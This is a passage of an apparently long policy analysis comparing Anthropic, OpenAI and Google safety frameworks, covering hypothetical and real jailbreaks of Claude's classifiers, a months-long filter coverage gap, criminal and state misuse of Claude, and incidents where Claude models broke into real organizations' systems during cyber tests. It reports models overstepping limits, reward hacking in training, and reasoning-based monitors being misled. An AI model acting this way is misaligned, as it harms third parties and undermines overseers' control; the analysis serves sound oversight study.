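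| B. Novice study | OpenAI | Optional fast track; "reasonable grounds" test for EU models | Need for an "urgent response"; "reasonable grounds" | Nobody named for the trigger; then SAG and chief executive | New assessment, for EU models only | "Urgently" on the fast track; otherwise none | Nothing required |
| B. Novice study | Google | Review of outside evaluations "as appropriate" | None | Nobody named | Nothing | None | Nothing required |
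| C. Rival's release | Anthropic | Marginal risk analysis | Industry-wide risk is "high" | Chief executive and RSO, plus board and Trust if the argument plays a major role | Nothing, unless Anthropic relies on the argument | Next Risk Report | The comparison and the part it played |
| C. Rival's release | OpenAI | Marginal risk | "Rigorously confirm" | SAG, then chief executive | Nothing; OpenAI may lower its safeguards on conditions | None | An acknowledgment, if OpenAI lowers them |
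| C. Rival's release | Google | Rivals' safeguards as a factor in residual risk | None | Unnamed governance function | Nothing; Google may find weaker safeguards acceptable | None | Nothing required |

### The jailbreak

Only OpenAI has a clause written for this event, and whether it applies depends on what the company had expected. If its Safeguards Report assumed that no universal jailbreak would work on more than 10 percent of requests and that staff would patch any new one within three days, the safeguards failed on both counts. If the report instead assumed that such jailbreaks would appear and allowed two weeks for a patch, a ten-day repair was within plan, and OpenAI could reasonably decide that nothing had gone wrong. The testers would not know what OpenAI had assumed. If a review did follow, the SAG could ask for more tests or stronger safeguards, and OpenAI wants the SAG's recommendations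 to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

Anthropic would have to say more in public, but later. It recommends that every developer of such a model make a strong case that its safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but says it can't guarantee that against attackers who keep adapting. A method that works on 70 of 100 requests is reliable, but whether ten days counts as sustained is debatable. Anthropic has to address in its next Risk Report whether it believes it is meeting the standard. That report may describe the classifier after its repair, so readers might learn of the jailbreak mainly through the description of the fix.

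Google could take no further action after the patch. When it assesses a model before release, it can already account for the chance that someone will get around the safeguards. If it did so here, staff might see no reason to revise the safety case. Google's aim of telling governments about an unmitigated risk could apply only until the patch on day 70.

### The novice study

The companies' policies differ most in how they treat the study. Anthropic ties its minimum protections to what a model can do. If the study is right, the model could "significantly help" people with basic technical training all along, and it should have had ASL-3 protections whatever Anthropic had decided earlier. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to repeat the study or respond to it by a set date. But Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk and sharing what it finds, and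 a Risk Report that ignored a serious outside study would be hard to reconcile with that promise.

OpenAI applies its Preparedness Framework to new or updated deployments, and this model's deployment is neither. OpenAI promises a review when it learns "significant new information", but only of the categories of danger it tracks, not of where a model falls within them. The fast track is available if someone asks for it. The framework also requires a High model to have sufficient safeguards before deployment, but it doesn't cover what happens to a model found to be High two months after deployment. The "reasonable grounds" test in the newer framework fills the gap for models under EU law, although OpenAI would send the result to a regulator and does not promise to publish it.

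Google's framework has no clear procedure for handling the study. There is no new version of the model to put through the two-part test and no safety case for staff to revise, and Google reviews outside evaluations only "as appropriate". Google's aim of informing governments would fit this finding better than the jailbreak, because a model that has reached a CCL and has no safeguards for it plainly poses an unmitigated risk. But Google would first have to decide that the model had reached the CCL, and no clause requires it to reassess the model.

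A company could fairly question the study because it had only thirty people per group and the stand-in task may be easier than the real procedure, though chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 12 to 3. These doubts are a reason to run a better trial, but they don't justify leaving the original determination alone, since it rested on a trial of the same size with shorter sessions.

### How a rival's release can lower safeguards

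The jailbreak and the study would normally give a company reason to tighten its protection. A rival's release can give it reason to relax it, because the release can reduce what the companies call marginal risk, the danger that one model adds to what is already available elsewhere.

Suppose 200 people want help with a biological weapon. The company's safeguards stop 95 percent of them, so ten get help. After the rival releases its model, the other 190 try it and half of them get help, which brings the total to 105. Without the company's safeguards, all 200 would get help, so the safeguards now stop 95 people, down from 190.

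If the company relaxes its safeguards so that they stop only 80 percent, it helps 40 people itself and the rival helps 80 of the remaining 160. The total rises from 105 to 120. Before the rival's release, the same change would have raised it from 10 to 40. Relaxing the safeguards therefore does half as much extra damage as before, but it still does some. (The arithmetic assumes that everyone who is blocked tries the other model, and that being blocked by one doesn't change the odds with the other.)

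OpenAI permits such a reduction only if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must then meet several conditions:

- It judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

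Safeguards that stop 80 percent of requests would be more protective than the rival's, which stop 50 percent. So would safeguards that stop 51 percent, although the total would then reach 149. The condition on overall risk therefore has to be the main limit on how far OpenAI could loosen its safeguards, and OpenAI doesn't say whether going from 105 to 120 would be a meaningful increase. Its promise to "keep" its safeguards more protective than the rival's is useful because, read literally, it would require OpenAI to tighten them again if the rival improved.

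OpenAI may also be able to weaken its safeguards without acknowledging the change. Whenever the SAG judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, and it could find weaker safeguards sufficient for OpenAI's next model on that basis. OpenAI must acknowledge a change when it adjusts the safeguards it "requires" in an area, but it is unclear whether a judgment about one new model would count.

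Anthropic allows the argument but makes it harder to use quietly. The company must first determine that AI systems like its own are creating a high level of risk across the industry. It must then describe how its models and protections compare with those of competitors, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. It must also state the risk from its own models in absolute terms, even if its contribution looks small next to that of its rivals. If the argument plays a major role, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report.

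For biology, a rival's weaker safeguards would not by themselves allow Anthropic to go below the ASL-3 minimum, because it has promised "equally or more robust measures over time". It would have to amend the policy first. Anthropic could still use the marginal argument to help justify keeping a model in service when the remaining risk is high. Its specific commitments about competitors would mostly strengthen its safeguards. If a rival adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a release to do so.

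Google sets the fewest conditions. It treats a rival's weaker safeguards as one of several factors in its estimate of residual risk, and it doesn't require special approval or disclosure of how they affected the estimate. Google may also accept security against theft of model weights that only matches what other developers apply to similar models, whereas OpenAI must keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's. Google reasons that strong security has limited social value unless the whole field adopts it. That is plausible if a thief can steal an equivalent model elsewhere, but if every developer measures itself against the others, none has a reason to strengthen its security first. Comparisons of security also rest on weaker evidence than comparisons of refusals, because outsiders can test a public model's refusals but not how well its developer guards its servers.

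Google doesn't list rivals' safeguards among the factors for misalignment and automated research. This makes sense because a competitor's careless monitoring doesn't make Google's own model less likely to evade control.

However, a rival cannot move a model back below OpenAI's or Google's biology threshold, because both companies use fixed baselines that don't depend on how many other models share a dangerous capability. OpenAI measures the help a model gives novices against the tools available in 2021, and Google uses a world without generative AI. A rival's model can loosen only the safeguard determination.

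The findings can also interact. If the rival's model is already public when the jailbreak appears, each person the jailbreak lets through already had an even chance of getting help elsewhere. In the simple model above, this halves the extra harm. Google could take that into account when deciding whether the jailbreak changes its safety case without anyone outside the company knowing.

### What the wording leaves open

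Much of the difference between Google and the other two companies is that Google says it "may" update its assessments after release, while OpenAI and Anthropic say what they "will" do. But how much "will" commits a company to depends on the words that follow it. OpenAI could quickly meet its commitment to "review" its safeguards. In its newer framework, it says it will update a Model Report "as appropriate", which leaves part of the decision to OpenAI. Anthropic says it will publish a report every three to six months, and outsiders can check whether it does.

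The adjectives are harder to interpret. The jailbreak result is quite precise. With 100 test requests, the true success rate on similar requests probably lies between about 60 and 80 percent. Both OpenAI and Google could accept that figure, but OpenAI could still deny that it was "reasonable evidence" of an unexpected failure, and Google could still call the resulting edit to the safety case immaterial. Laws use the same words, but regulators and courts gradually settle their meaning by applying them to cases. A voluntary policy has no such rulings, so the company's own reading stands.

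Google also doesn't specify who acts in its clauses on released models, where safety cases "may be updated" and material changes "will be submitted". Anthropic and OpenAI usually write "we", which is only slightly more specific. At each company, someone has to read the testers' email on day 60 and decide that it is more than a routine bug report, but none of the policies gives that job to a named person.

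At Anthropic and OpenAI, the decision then goes to people who are also responsible for the product. The chief executive is responsible for revenue and may have approved the original determination, so reopening it could mean both losing sales and admitting a mistake. Involving the chief executive still makes sense, because few other people can withdraw a major product within an hour. A policy could let one person declare that a trigger has been met and have someone else decide the response. None of the three policies separates those roles, though Google may do so internally.

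### How much discretion the examples justify

One argument for discretion is that nobody can foresee all the evidence that will matter. A clause written before the novice study might have listed higher benchmark scores as a trigger and missed what people can do with longer sessions. Automatic triggers could also respond to false alarms. The 70 successful answers might contain only textbook biology, and if a jailbreak automatically forced a withdrawal, a competitor could take a model off the market by publishing one. Fixed methods also go out of date. Anthropic once specified that it would use 1 percent of a model's training compute to draw out its abilities in tests, but it dropped such details because "specific methodologies may become outdated when new research developments are introduced".

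These are good arguments for letting a company decide what the evidence means, but much less persuasive ones for letting it decide whether to look or when to say what it found. A policy could require a written decision within 30 days of any credible report that a model is more capable, or less well protected, than the company had determined. That requirement would cover the study without anyone having predicted its method. If the jailbreak produced only textbook answers, the company could say so on day 90 and change nothing. Deciding whether a report is credible would still take judgment, but a company that rejected one would have to give a reason.

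A strict rule can also leave room for false alarms by changing what happens while staff are unsure. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts in training, staff still use their judgment, but doubt leads to a pause. For a released model, the equivalent might be to restrict biology answers until staff had fixed the jailbreak or shown it to be harmless. That would inconvenience some legitimate researchers for up to ten days in this example, which seems a modest drawback if the answers are dangerous.

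Discretion makes more sense for the rival's release. If every company had to reconsider its safeguards whenever a competitor launched a model with weaker ones, it would regularly have an occasion to relax them. The company needs firm conditions on any change it chooses to make, but it doesn't need a deadline for reassessment.

The main objection to discretion is that outsiders can rarely show that a company missed a trigger. Suppose the testers have heard nothing by day 160 except the announcement of a patch. They can't show that OpenAI broke its policy, because it may have held a review without telling them or decided that their evidence fell short. Google had no duty to act. With Anthropic, they can wait for the next Risk Report, and if it is late or omits the jailbreak, they have something specific to point to. If OpenAI's model began to answer requests it used to refuse after the rival's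 release, outsiders could notice and ask why there had been no public acknowledgment, but they couldn't tell whether OpenAI had deliberately reduced its safeguards or the model had a fault.

People with inside access can find out more. At least 200 Anthropic employees see each Risk Report without redactions, and roughly once a year an outside reviewer checks whether the company has followed its main procedures. Anthropic limits that review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it could catch a missing report but not a poor judgment about the novice study. OpenAI's embedded assessments could go further. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from within the company. The protocols cover discussions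 with employees and publication of findings. If the agreed scope extended to a released model's safeguards, an assessor could ask whether anyone had reviewed them after day 60.

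## Claude and the jailbreaks found after May 2025

Anthropic has faced real versions of the hypothetical jailbreak since May 2025, when it first activated its ASL-3 protections. There is no public record of a single jailbreak making the company reopen its safeguard determination. It has reassessed the protections twice, in its Risk Reports of February and August 2026. In February it weighed the jailbreak evidence and kept its conclusion. In August it raised its estimate of the risk because its filters had not run on some traffic for eleven months.

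### The decision to activate ASL-3

Anthropic had not decided that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but released it under ASL-3 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold for helping novices with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some stand-in tests for weapons work, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried.

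In one trial, participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those using a version of Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63 percent on average, against 25 percent for those with only the internet. The first group's score was 2.53 times as high, close to Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold of 2.8 times.

This designation was precautionary. Anthropic had planned it since the launch of Sonnet 3.7, partly to practice with the protections before it needed them, and said it might return to ASL-2 if further study showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published nine months later in February, still described "high uncertainty" about whether the company's ASL-3 models met the threshold. By then Anthropic required ASL-3 for every model at least as capable overall as Opus 4 and saved its expensive trials for weaker models. This is a cautious way to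 handle an open capability question, but it makes the safeguard determination much more important.

### What Anthropic claimed for its safeguards

The policy required safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interpreted this as requiring significant obstacles in the most likely paths to a weapon. The company conceded that a stricter reading was possible but thought it would be disproportionate.

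After consulting experts, Anthropic expected that a novice would need dozens of answers from the model over weeks or months. It therefore worried most about "highly effective universal jailbreaks", which get detailed, correct answers to most questions in a dangerous subject. Anthropic said at the launch that the new protections were not meant to stop narrower jailbreaks. The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons.

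The main protection was a set of real-time filters called Constitutional Classifiers. To build them, Anthropic wrote a "constitution" describing forbidden uses, acceptable uses that touch on the same subjects, and clearly harmless uses. It then had a model write examples of each and trained the classifiers on those examples. The first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which introduced a more efficient version.

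Skilled people are a harder test. In an early study, 405 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak that produced answers about as detailed as an unguarded model's. Anthropic then held a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four did so on all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50.

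Those results came from earlier classifiers. Anthropic planned to deploy smaller ones that blocked fewer harmless requests, and warned that they might be less robust. The release version blocked 98.3 percent of a set of attacks saved from earlier testing, compared with 93.1 percent for the older system. This is reassuring about known attacks but is little evidence of how well the release version would block new ones.

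Anthropic also argued that jailbreaks tend to make a model's answers worse. In the public challenge, the jailbroken answers earned about 70 percent as many points as an unguarded model's. This is weak evidence because, as the company acknowledged, most testers moved on as soon as they had a passing answer. On one of the eight questions, the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher.

A small trial supports the argument better. Anthropic split 24 novices into three groups of eight and asked them to plan how to acquire a virus. The group with an unguarded model did significantly better than the group with only the internet. The group using a known jailbreak did no better than the internet group, despite having an extra day. But the trial covered only one jailbreak, and Anthropic cautioned against assuming that others would degrade the answers as much.

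### How many jailbreaks the argument allows

Anthropic estimated that a highly effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available "1 day out of 5–10, or less". It counted a jailbreak as publicly available if a simple internet search would find it. A single jailbreak that Anthropic fixes quickly is consistent with that estimate, but frequent jailbreaks or slow fixes could push availability above it.

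If a new public jailbreak appears every 50 days and Anthropic repairs it in five, one is available 10 percent of the time, which is within the estimate. If repairs take 15 days instead, the share rises to 30 percent, which exceeds the estimate. The share also exceeds the estimate, at 33 percent, if repairs take five days but a new jailbreak appears every 15 days.

Slow repairs also matter because an attacker who needs two months of help will not get very far with a jailbreak that works for five days, but might with one that works for two months.

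Anthropic expected to fix many flaws in one to ten days, and fundamental ones in weeks to months. Its main method is to have a language model write many variations of a reported attack and then train the classifiers on them. In a test, Anthropic did this with the older half of a collection of attacks, and the success rate of the newer half fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. Building and checking the new classifier took less than three hours, though deploying it could take days. The new classifier also blocked more harmless questions. On one set of biology questions, the false positive rate rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent.

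The safeguards report also contained a stronger reassessment trigger than the policy did. Anthropic listed what it would monitor, including the public availability of universal jailbreaks. If Anthropic learned of a meaningful change that could materially weaken its argument, the Responsible Scaling Officer would investigate and take "appropriate corrective action within 30 days". This commitment includes every part of a good trigger clause except disclosure.

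The commitment seems to have been short-lived. In the February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic repeated most of the monitoring list but left out the 30-day investigation. It also discussed the jailbreaks of the previous nine months without mentioning any RSO investigation of them.

### The jailbreaks found in private

Before Opus 4 launched, bounty participants and other testers had found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic had a fix for each. Those findings were part of the original determination.

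Between May 2025 and February 2026, bounty participants and outside testers found more jailbreaks, including a limited number of universal ones. Anthropic gave no individual dates. It had fixed all but the latest, which it was still working on. Most of the jailbreaks seemed to make the model's answers worse, though the company had done only limited testing. It knew of no universal jailbreak that had become public.

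Anthropic therefore fixed these flaws through the process it had assumed in its determination, but more slowly than it had assumed. It said the flaws "took longer to remediate than we had hoped" and promised to return to the subject in its next report. It then compared the evidence with its 2025 estimate, found its safeguards still sufficient, and rated the risk "very low but not negligible". This counts as a formal reassessment, although a reporting schedule prompted it and the jailbreaks did not change the outcome.

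Anthropic had published only some of the figures that its argument depends on:

| Figure | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time with a public universal jailbreak available | Estimate of 1 day in 5–10, or less | No known cases |
| Number of jailbreaks found privately | "A small number" before launch | No number |
| Repair time | Often 1–10 days; longer for fundamental flaws | Longer than hoped; no number |
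| Effort needed to find a universal jailbreak | 50 hours on average, with earlier classifiers | No new number |
| Damage to the model's answers | One jailbreak no more useful than the internet | "Sometimes" substantial, from limited testing |

Outsiders can't tell from these figures whether testers were finding jailbreaks more often or whether repairs were getting slower.

The single figure in Anthropic's estimate also leaves out jailbreaks found privately. Suppose testers find a universal jailbreak every 60 days and each repair takes 30 days. A known weakness is then open half the time, and anyone who discovers it independently can use it. The figure for public jailbreaks still stays at zero as long as nobody posts the jailbreak online.

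By February 2026 Anthropic had also given a lower priority to offline monitoring, one way of noticing secret use, because the results had not been actionable enough. In 2025 the company had called this monitoring, in which slower and more powerful classifiers check past conversations, "an important backstop". Its contractors had found no universal jailbreaks in private online forums, but Anthropic admitted that they might have failed to get into the right ones.

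The case for Anthropic's conclusion is that a serious weakness would probably reach its bounty program first, since it had raised the top payment from $26,000 to $45,000 and more than 100 people a month were taking part. This is sensible, but Anthropic's later experience with government testers weakens it. The UK's AI Security Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a review of the August report. If one team can find jailbreaks that bounty participants miss, a lack of serious reports from the bounty program is weaker evidence that none exist.

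The institute did have advantages that an attacker would lack. Anthropic said in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that it had given British and American government testers direct access to the classifiers' scores, so they could see how close each attempt came to succeeding. The company treats their work as a complement to the bounty program, which makes their findings part of the repair process that the determination assumed.

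### The Fable 5 jailbreak of June 2026

The most disruptive jailbreak concerned cybersecurity, so it did not test the ASL-3 determination on biology. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government imposed export controls on it and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

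The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the finding from the start. In its initial statement, quoted by Willison (2026), the company called the finding a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". It later described the jailbreak as minor, meaning that it unlocked only requests in the "safety margin", which are probably harmless but blocked by the classifiers as a precaution. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

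Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* noted that the classifier also rejects harmless programming tasks more often. Anthropic said US government researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

The resolution was informal but unusually well explained. Anthropic published its tests and reasoning but did not mention a determination under its policy, which has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. The government's order had a much stronger effect than any clause in the policy would have had. It took a released model out of service before the two sides had agreed on how serious the jailbreak was.

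Anthropic responded after the relaunch by publishing a draft of a common scale that rates the severity of cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. Staff may raise the resulting level but not lower it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0, and the Amazon finding probably would too if Anthropic's account of it is right.

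The scale could be a useful basis for a reassessment trigger. For example, Anthropic could promise a written review of its safeguards after any jailbreak at level 3 or above. So far it has proposed using the scale only to decide how urgently to respond, and it has not produced an equivalent for biology.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published its second Risk Report and raised its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), ai.rud.is linked the change to a gap in the classifiers' coverage that Anthropic had not noticed earlier.

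From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms it uses to collect human feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That is an average of about 2,700 exchanges per person, far more than the dozens of queries in Anthropic's threat model. thezvi reported that the traffic had been labelled "internal use", and that Anthropic mainly worried that it might have made similar mistakes elsewhere.

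In its 2025 argument, Anthropic said that if harmful answers got through because the classifiers were down, it would treat that period as somewhat worse than one with a universal jailbreak available. It expected such periods to be rare. This one affected a limited group of contractors, not the public, so it does not show that the 2025 estimate was wrong for ordinary users. But it began when Anthropic first deployed the safeguards and continued through the February Risk Report. Anthropic had promised to check for persistent changes in its safeguards and inconsistencies between products, and those checks did not catch the problem for eleven months.

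A configuration error in the safeguards, not a jailbreak, prompted the August revision, a formal reassessment that changed an earlier result. The public learned of it about four months after the gap closed. thezvi found that the discussion of classifiers mostly repeated earlier reports, and his review mentions no figures for the repair times that Anthropic had promised to revisit.

Anthropic has since loosened the filters for ordinary users. On 7 August it updated Fable 5's biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that, in tests, the system switched to a weaker model after a biology question about 85 percent less often than before the update. The company presented this as a reduction in false alarms. If the new filters are also easier to get around, the August report might not show it, because its coverage date was 15 July. The next Risk Report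 is due by February 2027.

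## Claude: misuse campaigns, agent incidents and later risk assessments

Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in August 2026 after finding that Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during tests. There is no public record of a similar reassessment after criminals and state-linked hackers used Claude against dozens of targets in 2025. Much of the difference comes from Anthropic's policy, which covers misaligned models but has no threshold for cyberattacks.

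### Misuse campaigns without a threshold

Anthropic described the first major case in an announcement of 27 August 2025, which Longterm Wiki has archived. A criminal had used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including healthcare providers and government bodies, and then threatened to publish it. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. Claude helped at most stages, from breaking into networks to working out how much to demand. Anthropic banned the accounts, built a classifier to detect similar activity and passed technical details to the authorities.

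In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign, which it disclosed on 13 November. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organizations and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each attack. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting login details that did not work. Anthropic spent about ten days mapping the operation, banned accounts as it found them and warned the affected organizations.

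Anthropic resolved both cases informally. In November it said that the barriers to sophisticated cyberattacks had dropped substantially, and that the same abilities made Claude valuable for defense. This was a judgment about capability, but Anthropic made it outside its safety framework.

In its March 2025 notes on version 2.1 of the framework, Anthropic described capability thresholds in two areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and automated AI research. The policy listed cyber operations as a subject for further investigation but set no level at which stronger protections became mandatory, so Anthropic had no determination on cyber operations to reopen.

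Cyberattacks rarely cause a catastrophe on their own, which is one argument for leaving them out. If all 17 extortion victims had each paid $500,000, they would have lost $8.5 million in total, far below the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But capability thresholds concern what a model could do, and a campaign in which the model carries out most of the attack is evidence of its capabilities even if the damage is small. OpenAI has thresholds for cybersecurity, so the same campaign run on one of its models could have cast doubt on an existing determination.

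Anthropic has since collected better evidence of this sort. Its September 2026 threat report (Anthropic, 2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including suspected state-sponsored operations. Anthropic tried to measure "uplift", meaning how much more harm the attackers did with AI than they could have done without it. High enough uplift can put a model over Anthropic's biology threshold, but no amount of uplift in cybersecurity would put a model over a threshold.

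Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model the company had released, but presented those results separately from its RSP evaluations. thezvi found it odd that Anthropic still excluded cyber risks from the main threats in its Risk Reports.

### The break-ins during evaluations

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Anthropic began to check its own tests (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of a total of three real organizations.

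The tests were hacking exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. As usual in such tests, the models ran without the classifiers that protect released versions. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organizations by the end of July, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

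Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July and published its findings a week later. At that point it considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model in a test.) It noted that the newest of the three models had stopped after recognizing that its target was real, and took this as a reason for cautious optimism.

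On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. Internet access was intentional in those tests, which made the operational explanation less convincing.

In September Anthropic withdrew its July explanation, which had relied on the models' written reasoning. That reasoning repeatedly described the real internet as part of a simulation. For a longer assessment, researchers restarted the models from various points in the recorded runs, changed the evidence and checked whether the models acted differently. Mythos 5 kept attacking even when the edits made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The newest model kept attacking in most of the reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

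Anthropic now attributes the incidents to two forms of misalignment. These are biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. The company considers the incidents more severe than any it had reported before, but not a new kind of misalignment. It found no sign that the models had pursued goals of their own or tried to evade oversight.

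#### The incident that the first search missed

Anthropic found a fourth incident in August while gathering records for METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January 2026. The AI agents that searched for relevant records in July had missed a set of them. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other cases as severe.

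The January incident took place before Anthropic published its first Risk Report, which rated misalignment risk "very low", but nobody had found it by then, so the company could not take it into account. Even a well-written trigger for field evidence would have failed, because someone has to look for the evidence. Anthropic looked only after a competitor disclosed a breach, the kind of event that the EU code counts as possible grounds for reassessment.

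#### Pauses, new controls and an outside inquiry

On 31 August 2026, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It had also paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of this work had resumed by the end of August.

Anthropic built a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to verify that their environments are sealed, tell the model which systems it may attack, and monitor every run as it happens.

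Anthropic had also intervened in training earlier in the year. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the assigned task. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. It presented all these steps as operational measures, not as the result of a determination under its policy, so on their own they were informal resolutions.

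US Representative Greg Casar (2026) called Anthropic's answers to his questions about the incidents insufficient. He objected that the company had not released the logs he requested or addressed how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorized containers. Anthropic later published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident. It also signed an agreement that gives METR at least eight weeks to investigate, with wide access to transcripts and permission to discuss confidential information with employees.

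### A higher rating for misalignment

Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in its second Risk Report, published three weeks after it found the first incidents. The Next Web quoted Anthropic's reason as "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". The report's coverage date fell eight days before Anthropic began searching for incidents, so the policy would have allowed the company to leave them out.

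This was a formal reassessment, timed by the reporting schedule, and field evidence changed its result. Anthropic added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" and that it had raised the rating to allow for greater uncertainty. The company had Mythos 5 review the draft with access to internal documents and discussions, and according to that review, senior staff had argued on both sides.

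thezvi thought that "very low" had never been a defensible rating. One step in Anthropic's argument puts the risk from engineered misalignment, which someone causes on purpose, at "low", and the total risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts. He also doubted Anthropic's claim that its monitoring would reveal serious misbehavior, since the company had overlooked the break-ins until OpenAI's disclosure.

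Anthropic's September tests support the second objection. Its new real-time monitors reliably caught the behavior seen in the incidents. But its new slower monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterward, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A safeguard that the model's mistaken reasoning can mislead supports a low rating less strongly than one that checks where the model's network traffic goes.

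The September assessment also includes results for newer models from a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic called the 30 percent rate concerning but was unsure how well it predicts behavior outside a simulation. Anthropic's pre-release testing had not revealed misalignment this severe, and the company has since added tests for these behaviors.

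The timing of the Risk Report was fortunate, because if Anthropic had published it on 10 July, the policy would not have required another until January 2027. The rating might still have changed sooner, because Anthropic also updates its assessment of alignment risk when it releases a major new model. Anthropic repeated the "low" rating on 1 September in the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

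### Sabotage reports and other assessments of new models

Anthropic began to publish separate assessments of misalignment risk before its policy required them. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), appeared on 28 October 2025 as practice for possible future duties. It examined whether the company's summer 2025 models might take harmful actions on their own that contributed to a later catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. METR reviewed the work. Although the models were already in use, the full report omitted most of the evidence from after Opus 4's release (Anthropic, 2025).

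When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it promised a sabotage report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Its policy at the time required a formal case about misalignment only for models above its threshold for automated research. Anthropic had placed Opus 4.6 below that threshold with some difficulty, so rather than rely on that judgment alone, it published its *Sabotage Risk Report* on the model on 10 February 2026.

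Anthropic usefully did much of the analysis that crossing the threshold would have required, without treating the model as having crossed it. However, it published the report at least four days after the model's system card, so the public could not read the case for accepting the risk when the card appeared.

On the same day, Anthropic corrected the Opus 4.6 *System Card* (2026), which had said the company's promise covered "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. The corrected text limits the promise to "frontier models", wording that Anthropic said matched the original promise. Anthropic might therefore not need to write a report for a small, cheap model that outperforms Opus 4.5.

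In April 2026 a large jump in capability led to another assessment. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model so far but also significantly more capable than any earlier one, and customers and staff used it with less supervision. Anthropic kept the overall rating at "very low" but acknowledged that the risk was higher than for previous models.

| Date | Assessment | What prompted it | Misalignment risk |
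|---|---|---|---|
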